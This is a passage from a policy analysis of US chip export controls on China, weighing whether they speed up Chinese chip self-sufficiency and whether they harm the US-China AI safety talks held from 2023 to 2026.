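The main objection is that China would have done all this anyway. FDD, a hawkish think tank that defends the controls, made this argument in September 2025. It noted that China set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made self-reliance a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015, while American chip controls only began to take shape after 2019. It argued that the controls hinder Beijing's plan by withholding the tools, memory and design software that China can't yet make reliably.

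CSIS traces the ambition back further, to a 2006 science plan that called for self-sufficiency in chips. A technical roadmap from September 2015 set targets for Chinese toolmakers to supply half of the equipment for chips of 90 to 32 nanometres by 2020, and 30% of the equipment for chips of 20 to 14 nanometres by 2025. It also called for China to make its own immersion lithography machines, the best kind of deep-ultraviolet machine, before 2025, and the more advanced EUV machines before 2030. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the main controls began.

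These facts show that Beijing wanted independence early, but not how fast it would have achieved it without the controls. In AI chips, the plan had achieved very little by itself. If Huang's figure is right, Chinese companies were still buying almost all their AI chips from Nvidia several years after 2015. They switched to Chinese chips in large numbers only when Washington made Nvidia's scarce and, later, when Beijing told them to.

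ITIF, unlike FDD, argues that cutting American companies off from China speeds up Chinese progress. Its best example is Huawei's Ascend 910. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, made the 910 in 2019. After the United States blocked this, Huawei moved production to the mainland, and by 2022 it had the 910B, which ITIF calls a slight improvement. But this can also be read as a delay, since Huawei spent about two years getting back to roughly where it had been while Nvidia moved on to the H100. Part of the recovery also depended on foreign manufacturing. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found a TSMC-made processor inside a 910B. The processor had evidently reached Huawei through an intermediary.

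Both accounts could be partly right. Huawei's products fell behind, while Chinese factories learned to make an AI chip that Huawei would otherwise have kept ordering from Taiwan.

CSIS complicates ITIF's argument by pointing out that China made some of its greatest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where the United States imposed no controls. Foreign companies taught Chinese ones the business. Tesla's Shanghai factory now gets more than 95% of its parts in China, and those suppliers also serve Tesla's rivals. The big foreign chip toolmakers trained Chinese chipmakers too, and before October 2022 some of them did research on advanced processes for Chinese clients. CSIS cautions against concluding that controls would have stopped China's solar or car industries. But the cases show that selling to China doesn't guarantee it will stay dependent.

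### Stronger motives and less help

A simple formula keeps the two effects apart. Progress depends on how hard China tries and on how much it gets for each yuan it spends. Suppose the controls raise effort by a fraction a and reduce the results of each unit of effort by a fraction b. They speed China up only if

(1 + a) × (1 − b) > 1

If the controls lead China to spend 50% more on its chip industry, for example, they speed that industry up as long as they cut the progress each yuan buys by less than a third.

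CSIS makes a similar distinction in words, arguing that the controls clearly increased China's desire to build its own tools but that progress depends on more than desire. It found that research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. It suggests that the 2018 to 2020 measures raised Chinese effort (high a) while still letting toolmakers buy American parts and hire American experts (low b). The 2022 and 2023 rules cut off much of that help when Chinese effort was already close to its maximum, so b rose and a hardly did.

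CSIS offers this only as a plausible reading. Growth may also have slowed because Chinese factories rushed to stockpile foreign tools, which left them less money for Chinese ones. The figures also omit Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries, which publish no accounts and may be the most important part of the effort.

The formula also suggests that controls on finished chips and controls on tools have different effects. A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers without taking away anything it needs to build its own, so a rises and b hardly changes. A ban on tools likewise gives Chinese toolmakers customers, but it makes production harder for every Chinese chip factory. ITIF, which calls the chip controls a failure, accepts this distinction and wants to keep the restrictions on advanced tools because "it's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish".

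### How far China had got by late 2026

Huawei can design a competitive chip more easily than Chinese factories can make one in quantity. Its Ascend 910C runs trained language models at an estimated 60 to 70% of the H100's speed, according to Hart, and processes 4-bit numbers at about a seventh of the B300's speed. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei still trails Nvidia's best chips and partly compensates by linking many processors into large clusters. Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt. Epoch AI forecasts Huawei's total output at less than 4% of Nvidia's, a far wider gap than the one in chip speed.

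Factory yield, the share of chips that work, is one limit on China's output of advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes Huawei's Ascend AI chips on a 7-nanometre-class process with deep-ultraviolet machines. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40% of them worked, up from 20% a year earlier. SMIC doesn't publish yields, and they have probably risen since. At a 40% yield, a factory needs twice as many silicon wafers as at 80% to make the same number of working chips, which uses up scarce machine time as well as money. TechInsights confirmed in December 2025 that SMIC had made a Huawei phone processor on a newer process that approached the 5-nanometre class without matching it. Taiwan's TSMC was by then starting production at 2 nanometres.

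High-bandwidth memory may hold Huawei back even more. Chinese companies could import it until December 2024, and Huawei built up a large stock. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that CXMT, China's leading maker of working memory, could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. The 910C needs eight stacks, so this would be enough for roughly 250,000 chips, which together would have the arithmetic speed of about 200,000 H100s. That is a tenth of the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Huawei can add to this from its stock and from memory of its own design, which it announced in September 2025, but it has not said how much of that memory it makes.

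Lithography is the longest-standing obstacle. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Shenzhen team that included former ASML engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. The machine generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The 2015 roadmap, which predates the main controls by seven years, had set almost the same date for Chinese-made EUV machines.

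If China always planned to have EUV by 2030 and gets it by then, the controls have not sped it up much. But Chinese toolmakers usually miss their targets, so meeting this one might itself be a sign of acceleration. In a September 2024 analysis cited by CSIS, the stockbroker Bernstein expected China to beat the goals it set in 2015 for chip design and manufacturing, and perhaps to miss those for tools and materials.

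The tool controls therefore still constrain China, most clearly on EUV machines and on the equipment for advanced memory. In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied only 9.6% of the equipment that factories in China bought, by CSIS's count, or 15% by Bernstein's, and nearly all of what they supplied was for older kinds of chips. The controls took effect slowly because China bought equipment early. The three largest American toolmakers increased their sales in China faster than in the rest of the world in every year from 2016 to 2024, and in July 2024 the heads of two Dutch toolmakers, ASML and ASM, said that Chinese customers had bought more than they could yet "digest". A stockpile runs down as machines wear out and factories grow, so the controls on tools and spare parts should constrain China more over time.

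### The H200s that Beijing would not let in

Nvidia's H200 is the best recent test of how China responds when Washington relaxes its controls. By May 2026, four months after BIS eased its rules on the chip, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies to buy it, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but no chips had been delivered. On 14 July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee that exports so far were "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that he called them "trivial" at the same hearing.

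In August Beijing began to let in some Nvidia H200 chips, and ByteDance and Tencent took the first deliveries (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*). Chinese officials issued import licences case by case and required companies to keep most of the allowance the US had approved, up to 100,000 chips per company, outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Most of those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

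*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong by early November. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China and had left them out of its forecast, but she gave no reason.

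The figure of 600,000 is uncertain. The $2.4 billion that Nvidia reported for the quarter to 25 October comes to $4,000 per chip if divided among that many, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either most of the stockpile came from other quarters or from sales that Nvidia had not yet counted, or the anonymous sources' figure is too high.

The episode may show that Beijing now limits foreign chips even when it can have them. Slow American licensing explains the lack of deliveries in the first months, but not in the autumn, when the chips had already reached Hong Kong. By then Kessler was pressing his own staff to approve sales faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Weak demand doesn't fit either, because at the end of October a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight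 H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips make more sense as protection for a young industry than as a response to security fears, though those fears are not easy to dismiss. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, a weaker chip than the H200. But The Information reported in July 2026 that officials would let companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek buy limited numbers of H200s, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, to train models, and wanted them to run the finished models on Chinese processors. If Beijing mainly feared hidden switches in American chips, it would be unlikely to let its best laboratories train on them. Chinese chips are least adequate for training, so Beijing allows foreign chips for that and reserves for Huawei and its rivals the work their products can already do.

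Beijing may also be withholding a purchase that Nvidia and President Trump both want, hoping to get better chips or other concessions. It could be doing this and protecting Huawei at the same time, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counts. Chinese planners also had reason to doubt that an American licence would last. Washington had reversed its policy on the H20 twice in 2025, so an official who let the country's data centres depend on the H200 would have risked losing access to it.

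Whatever the motive, this policy slows Chinese AI developers. The 600,000 H200s would have raised China's total computing power by some 30%. By the formula that converts a compute gap into time, that would have saved developers a little over a month if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Beijing would have taken the chips if it cared only about the next model.

The case supports FDD's prediction that Beijing would not allow a lasting dependence on American technology if Washington relaxed the controls. It gives less support to FDD's claim that repeal would speed up substitution because Chinese firms would stockpile and copy what they bought. That may be true of chipmaking tools, whose suppliers teach their customers, but a company that rents out or trains on an H200 learns little about how to make one. Beijing also has not turned against American chips altogether. ByteDance, Alibaba and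 Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that the controls allow. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, though it is unclear whether they will clear Chinese customs.

### What economists have measured

The H200 shows what Beijing wants now, after years of controls, but an older American rule gives better evidence on whether controls themselves make Chinese companies innovate. In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain goods with both civilian and military uses if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were going to China's military. A draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories, and BIS removed 18 after public comments. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported controlled goods before 2007 with firms that had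 imported only the removed ones, and treats the difference in how the two groups changed as the effect of the rule.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of the 2007 rule |
|---|---|
| Imports of controlled goods from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research spending by affected firms | +49.1% |
| Patent applications by affected firms | +41.3% |
| Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in controlled fields | +361% |

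The critics' strongest evidence is the response of Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods, which concentrated their innovation on exactly what the United States had restricted. Firms that lost their imports innovated more broadly. The effects grew over time and came mainly from private firms.

In the formula, a was about 0.49. If patents are a fair measure of results, their 41.3% rise implies that each yuan of research became only about 5% less productive. The controls would have slowed Chinese innovation only if that loss had exceeded one third, so by this measure the 2007 rule sped it up.

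There are good reasons not to apply this directly to the present controls. A patent application is not a working product, and Chinese authorities have often paid companies to file them. BIS chose which goods to remove based partly on their military importance and partly on whether other countries sold them, so the two groups were not quite alike. Most importantly, only the United States imposed the 2007 rule, and it covered many fairly ordinary goods. The Netherlands and Japan have joined the chip controls, which also stop American engineers from helping restricted factories, so b is almost certainly larger now. A second study, summarised in CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis*, partly answers the concern about quality. It found that American controls on dual-use technology between 2007 and 2019 led Chinese manufacturers to produce "more high-quality innovations".

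The same thing happened when China restricted exports. In 2010 Beijing cut its export quotas for rare earths, metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. China was nearly the only supplier. Laura Alfaro and co-authors, whom Liu and colleagues cite, tabulated how much rare earth each industry uses and compared heavy users with other industries. Outside China, innovation and exports rose in the industries that used rare earths heavily. Companies that could not easily do without rare earths looked for ways to use them more efficiently, and mines elsewhere became worth opening.

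But despite the innovation, rich countries still largely depended on China for rare earths after fifteen years of greater effort with the best equipment in the world. When China restricted exports again in 2025, car factories in several countries cut or stopped production within weeks. If chips are similar, the controls could make Chinese companies much more inventive but still leave them dependent on foreign technology for a long time.

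Other studies measure what the controls cost the United States and provide little evidence about Chinese progress. Crosignani and colleagues found that the affected American suppliers stopped selling to the restricted Chinese customers but struggled to find new ones at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost a combined $130 billion in market value, as well as profits, bank loans and jobs.

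CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* appears to contradict this. It sorted the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index by whether the controls had affected them, based on what their managers had told investors. In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies spent 68% more on research than in the two years before, and the others spent 27% more. After the restrictions on Huawei in 2019, both groups had raised their spending by about 30%.

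The two findings are compatible because Crosignani and colleagues measured how share prices and sales reacted in every industry since the late 1990s, while CSIS measured research at large chip companies during the biggest boom in their history. The October 2022 rules covered AI chips, so the companies they affected were also the ones that profited most from the demand for AI, as CSIS points out. Its figures show that the boom outweighed any loss, but not how much more the companies would have spent on research if they had also had the Chinese sales. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) tries to estimate this by modeling four degrees of separation from China, on the assumption that lost revenue means less research. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* raises the same concern over a longer period.

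The lost sales count in the no-regret test even if they are small. They may be close to zero while Nvidia can sell every advanced chip it makes to American buyers. They would grow if the AI boom slowed, or if Huawei used its protected home market to compete in other countries.

### What Beijing would have done otherwise

Nobody can observe T₀, and the evidence about it conflicts. Nvidia's former 95% share suggests that Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips for years. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that Chinese policy restricts foreign companies' access to the market as Chinese companies become more capable. Together, these suggest that China would have bought from Nvidia until Huawei was good enough, then squeezed Nvidia out. If so, the controls started the change early, and how early depends on how long Huawei would have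 taken to catch up without the customers that the controls sent it.

Suppose, with invented dates, that a government determined to replace American chips would do so by 2034 without the controls and by 2033 with them. The controls then speed up self-sufficiency by one year. If a less determined government would have kept buying American chips until 2045, and the controls lead it to become self-sufficient by 2035, they speed it up by ten years.

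A Chinese government that is racing the United States on AI would probably want its own chips even without the controls, because it would be foolish to rely on its rival for the main input. A government that sincerely wants an AI safety agreement has less reason to pay for worse chips, so the controls are likely to change its behaviour more. But after a US export ban nearly destroyed ZTE in 2018, even a sincere government would have had ordinary commercial reasons to want its own chips. European and Japanese governments have such reasons too, without any thought of racing. The controls therefore probably speed up China's chip industry more if its government is sincere, though perhaps not by much.

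The damage also depends on when AI becomes dangerous. If China's government is racing to build advanced AI, earlier self-sufficiency means the controls stop working sooner. If the critical years are the late 2020s, as Amodei and many others in the industry expect, it hardly matters whether China can do without American chips in 2033 or 2034, and the months of delay the controls cause now matter much more. If the critical years come in the late 2030s, the United States may have used up its advantage too early. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore worry less about China's chip self-sufficiency than people who expect it late.

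If the Chinese government is sincere, delaying it is less valuable, but pushing China to make its own chips still does harm. American companies lose sales, Washington loses some bargaining power, and a separate Chinese supply chain may make an agreement harder to verify. A sincere government might also be replaced by one that races, and the United States would be less able to slow it if China no longer needed Nvidia's chips.

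These effects are hard to undo. New factories stay open, and programmers who have rewritten their software for Ascend chips have less reason to switch back. Jin and colleagues describe how Huawei, after losing access to parts of Google's Android system, developed the open operating system OpenHarmony, on which other companies now build their own products. China's chips have not reached that stage. Chinese buyers who pay triple prices for H200s would plainly return to Nvidia if their own government let them. Beijing did not change its position when Washington relaxed the controls once after several years of restrictions.

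## Whether the controls damage safety talks with Beijing

If China's government is sincere, the worst thing the controls could do is prevent a safety agreement. Even cutting the chance of a five-year agreement by about 3 percentage points could lose more time for safety than the controls gain. Unlike a factory that China builds early, an agreement that is never reached can't be observed, so the evidence has to come from theory and from how the talks have gone so far.

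Controls could harm safety cooperation by convincing Beijing that Washington is hostile and would break its word. They could also lead Beijing to withhold cooperation until it gets chips, or push China to build a separate supply chain whose chips would be harder for foreign inspectors to count.

### Trust and costly signals

The political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) explains how rival states can come to trust each other. Kydd defines trust as one state's belief that another would rather cooperate than take advantage of it. How strong that belief has to be for the state to cooperate depends on what it could gain and lose.

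Suppose Beijing is considering a safety agreement. Let t be the probability, in Beijing's view, that Washington would comply. Let c be Beijing's gain if both sides comply, and d its loss if it complies and Washington cheats. Joining is worthwhile when

t × c > (1 − t) × d, which means t > d / (c + d)

With invented values of 4 for c and 6 for d, Beijing would have to be more than 60% confident in Washington.

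Promises do little to raise t, because a government that planned to cheat would make them too. Kydd's answer is the costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would not. In his model, two states deal with each other twice, first over part of what is at stake and then over the rest. If the first part is big enough, an untrustworthy state would rather seize it at once than wait for the second, so a state that cooperates is probably trustworthy. But the first part must be small enough for a trustworthy state to risk losing. Kydd's main example is Mikhail Gorbachev, who agreed in 1987 to destroy more than twice as many intermediate-range missiles as the United States did, and announced a year later that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000, asking for nothing in return.

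A new chip control could have the opposite effect and lower Beijing's estimate of t. How far depends on how surprising the control is. Suppose Beijing starts at 70%. It thinks that a trustworthy American government would tighten the rules half the time and an untrustworthy one nine times in ten. After a tightening, its estimate should be

(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9) = 0.56

which is below the 60% it needs. If Beijing thinks that both kinds of government would tighten nine times in ten, the new rule tells it nothing and t stays at 70%.

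By 2026 Beijing had seen presidents of both parties restrict chip exports, so it probably learned little about American intentions from one more rule. On this view, most of the damage to trust came in October 2022 and the year after. A rule that broke a recent promise could still do a lot of harm, because an agreement depends on each side keeping its promises.

Relaxing the controls is not necessarily reassuring either. When Washington agreed to sell China the H200, it took 25% of the proceeds, so its motive could have been to raise money or keep China dependent. In DigiChina's collection of comments, Lizzi Lee describes a debate in Beijing between security hawks, who wanted to use American chips only as a short-term bridge, and officials who put development first. The hawks can cite new restrictions to support their case, even if Washington occasionally allows sales.

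### Linking safety to chips

China has previously cut off talks about shared dangers because of unrelated disputes. When Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing cancelled or suspended eight channels, including talks on climate change. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Even a government sincere about safety could do the same over chip controls, and might reason that a country trying to hold it back is not serious about cooperation.

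So far, though, Beijing has mostly answered chip controls with export controls of its own. In December 2024, one day after BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them, and ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi suspended both measures for a year when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October.

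Minerals gave Beijing a better way to put pressure on Washington than safety talks did. A shortage of rare earths can stop American factories within weeks, while cancelling AI talks would have done Washington little harm, since there were hardly any to cancel. Cancelling them would also have hurt China if its leaders really feared AI. Beijing will be more tempted to link safety talks to chip controls if the talks start to produce something that Washington would miss.

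### Counting chips that China makes itself

An agreement to limit dangerous AI would need a way to check compliance. Many proposals start with chips, because training a large model takes thousands of them and a few companies make nearly all the best ones. Yonadav Shavit set out a detailed scheme in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. The developer would keep records of the training run, so that an inspector could check that the snapshots came from the declared run. Governments would also track chips from the factory onwards, because a developer with a hidden stock could avoid the other checks.

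Tracking is easiest when the chips come from companies that cooperate with inspectors. If China makes its own, inspectors have to estimate the output of Chinese factories. Suppose a factory processes 1,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 80 AI chips, for a maximum of 80,000 chips. If inspectors know only that between 40% and 60% of the chips work, the factory could be making between 32,000 and 48,000 working chips a month. Over a year, the difference is 192,000 chips. If each is a third as fast as an H100, together they would have about four-fifths of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

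Kydd's condition also applies to Washington, which must decide whether to trust Beijing. If inspectors could catch Chinese cheating early, Washington's loss from being cheated might fall from 6 to 2, and the confidence it needs in Beijing would fall from 60% to 33%. Chips that inspectors can't count raise that threshold again.

However, the controls have already created a much larger uncertainty. Epoch AI's range for the number of chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 20 times as wide as the one in the example. If Nvidia had sold those chips legally, it would have a record of who bought them. Smuggling therefore makes counting chips harder today than Chinese production does.

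China's chip factories are also few and large. Inspectors could measure their yields, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium, and a government that would admit foreigners to its data centres would probably admit them to its chip factories. Beijing might prefer a verification system built partly on Chinese chips, since its regulators have alleged that Nvidia's H20 contains security risks. China would also have built much of its separate supply chain even without the controls. The harm from making China's chips harder to count therefore looks small for now, but it would grow if Chinese factories came to supply most of the country's compute.

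### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. BIS had extended the controls to the A800 and H800 only four weeks earlier.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI safety. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. On the same day, the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including a doubling of the rate on semiconductors to 50%.

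The Americans said afterwards that they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese called the talks professional and constructive, but said they had taken a stern position against American restrictions on China's AI. The two sides issued no joint statement. They discussed holding a second round that summer, but none had taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

China's complaint in Geneva suggests that it linked safety to chips, but China didn't refuse to continue the talks. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, describes that agreement as following from the Geneva talks.

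The Lima statement was a real change because China had not previously committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons decisions, as the United States, Britain and France had in 2022. But China gave up very little, since only a reckless government would let a machine decide on nuclear war. The statement also included no means of checking compliance. Two weeks later BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and China responded with its ban on metals, but neither leader withdrew the nuclear statement.

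### The talks resume in 2026

Under President Trump, the two governments held no official AI dialogue for more than a year and a half. They focused mostly on tariffs, chips and rare earths, and the Busan truce made it easier to resume the dialogue. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina, describes the Busan pledge as a promise by each side to avoid steps the other would see as a major escalation. He thinks the central purpose of the Beijing summit in May 2026 was to reaffirm that pledge, which didn't appear to happen.

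Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and could begin within four to eight weeks. They took about four months to begin. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, found that both sides had put the survival of their trade truce first and that neither had announced new export controls or tariffs. Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai was more hopeful and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue.

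Reuters reported in July, in the AsiaOne story, that according to analysts Beijing's priorities were Anthropic's Mythos model, how Washington would control the release of later models, and whether it would restrict Chinese open-weight models. Chips were not among them. A person involved in the preparations said that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Meanwhile, Washington had held off on adding DeepSeek, the memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, to avoid raising tensions.

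Some Chinese commentators did see chips as the main issue. Asia Times (2026) quotes the columnist Chen Xia, who expected the talks to produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses". Chen wrote that China truly cared about access to technology and easier export controls, and that the United States would not compromise on either. Chen also saw Trump's interest in talks as a tactic for the midterm elections in early November, after which the strategy of containing China would become more obvious. The remote-access rule followed the vote by about two weeks, which fits Chen's forecast but doesn't show that Washington had planned it that way.

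The first dialogue took place in New York in September, during the eighth round of US-China trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent, who run the trade talks, led it, according to the state broadcaster CCTV's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). On 24 September, a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the dialogue as part of the trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). In Geneva, by contrast, diplomats and security officials had led the talks.

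The new arrangement makes it easier to tie the safety talks to trade, because the people who discuss AI incidents also discuss tariffs and chips. A trade dispute could now stop the safety talks. But the trade teams meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the Geneva channel lacked.

Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that he called for AI safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, gives China's official list of results. Under the seventh item, the two governments would set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and open a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

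*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced much the same and added that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's English text still uses "AI".

Neither government said much about how the channel would work. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. In pre-summit talks, the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

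The Chinese side planned to settle the details in November. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to CCTV, explains that negotiators ran short of time in September. The proposed agenda started with shared definitions of "major risk" and serious loss of control. Negotiators would then decide which incidents each side had to report, how fast, with what information, and what would happen if one side failed to report. The account also wanted more countries to have a say. Chips are not on this agenda either.

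### November 2026

On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that the two sides had held technical conversations about AI but had nothing to announce, and called the subject "a work in progress" (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). Bessent sounded more positive in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, saying that the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). On 13 November, officials held the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which Trump and Xi had created in May to discuss tariff cuts.

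On 16 November the Commerce Department announced the rule on remote access, which restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres. Bessent was negotiating with the Chinese about AI safety, and his department had helped write the rule.

Beijing objected the next day through two ministries. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of departing from the leaders' "important consensus", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way", but also asked Washington to return to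 consultation.

The accusation that Washington broke its word damages safety talks more than the accusation of coercion, because a partner who breaks promises about chips might break them about AI. But it is not clear that Washington broke a promise. Xinhua's list of the September agreements contains no promise about chips, and the Busan pledge was vague. The rule was mainly meant to keep Chinese companies from getting around limits that had existed for years. To Beijing it still looked like a new restriction, since renting had been lawful.

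Despite this, Xi went to the airport to greet Trump on 18 November. He had not done that for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). They met for an hour the next day, the day the rule took effect. Xi spoke of managing differences. Trump told him that as long as the two of them were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem".

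Bessent gave the fullest account of what Trump and Xi agreed about AI. He told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, also reports his claim that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview he welcomed the limits on remote access and said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

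This goes further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, because nearly every army already uses software to find targets and nobody has said which decisions count as major. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted a week after Bessent's interview that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

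The evidence that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" is weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) takes the phrase from an interview Trump gave to NBC. The article converts sums into yen, which suggests the text was translated through Japanese, so Trump's exact words may have changed. The substance is more credible, because Trump also spoke elsewhere of doing "some joint guardrails" after the meeting. He reportedly told NBC that the two leaders had not discussed what the minimum would be.

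It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Rubio's technical conversations might have been part of it, but he described them only as an exchange of views. Reuters' report of Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen did not mention a round. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as set for November, in a picture caption to Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?"). If the round was delayed, the new rule is one possible reason and the crowded month, which included a summit, is another.

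### Did pressure bring Beijing to the table?

Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic, can argue that pressure helps the talks instead of getting in their way.

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Xi faced economic trouble at home and wanted to forestall new tariffs and export controls. This means the threat of new controls had some influence on Beijing, but not that controls already in force do. A threat loses its influence once the government carries it out. After 16 November, Beijing could no longer hope to prevent the remote-access rule, although it could still ask for licences or a milder final version.

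The offer of chips seems to have had much less influence. Beijing held up the H200s that Washington had approved, which suggests that it did not come to the talks for chips. Fear of American models better explains why it came. Lee thinks Anthropic's limited release of Mythos was at least part of the reason vague talk about governance became a serious discussion of cyberattacks. The controls may deserve some credit for this, because they probably account for two to five months of the American lead. But Anthropic would have built Mythos without them.

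The talks also put pressure on the controls. Washington spared more than 100 Chinese companies from its blacklist while it was preparing for the talks. A government set on racing would gladly attend a few meetings in return for that, so Beijing's attendance is weak evidence of its sincerity. CSIS thought Xi was trying to buy time and strategic space.

The United States may benefit from the talks even if China is racing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials think the talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American AI in the same way.

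### Whether the damage is small or hidden

Talks and controls have advanced side by side since 2023, as the table shows.

| Step in the talks | Chip policy at the time |
|---|---|
| November 2023: leaders agree to hold AI talks | BIS had tightened the rules four weeks earlier |
| May 2024: officials meet in Geneva | No major change since October 2023 |
| November 2024: statement on nuclear weapons | BIS restricted memory two weeks later |
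| 2025: no official AI talks | Washington reversed itself on the H20 twice |
| May 2026: leaders agree to official talks | BIS had eased the H200 rules in January |
| September 2026: first dialogue, incident channel agreed | Washington was holding back new blacklistings |
| November 2026: understanding on military AI | BIS announced the remote-access rule three days earlier |

On one reading, the damage is small. Three of the steps came within a month of a major tightening of the controls, and Beijing did not withdraw from any of them. If chips were the decisive obstacle, it would be hard to explain why Xi agreed to anything in November 2026.

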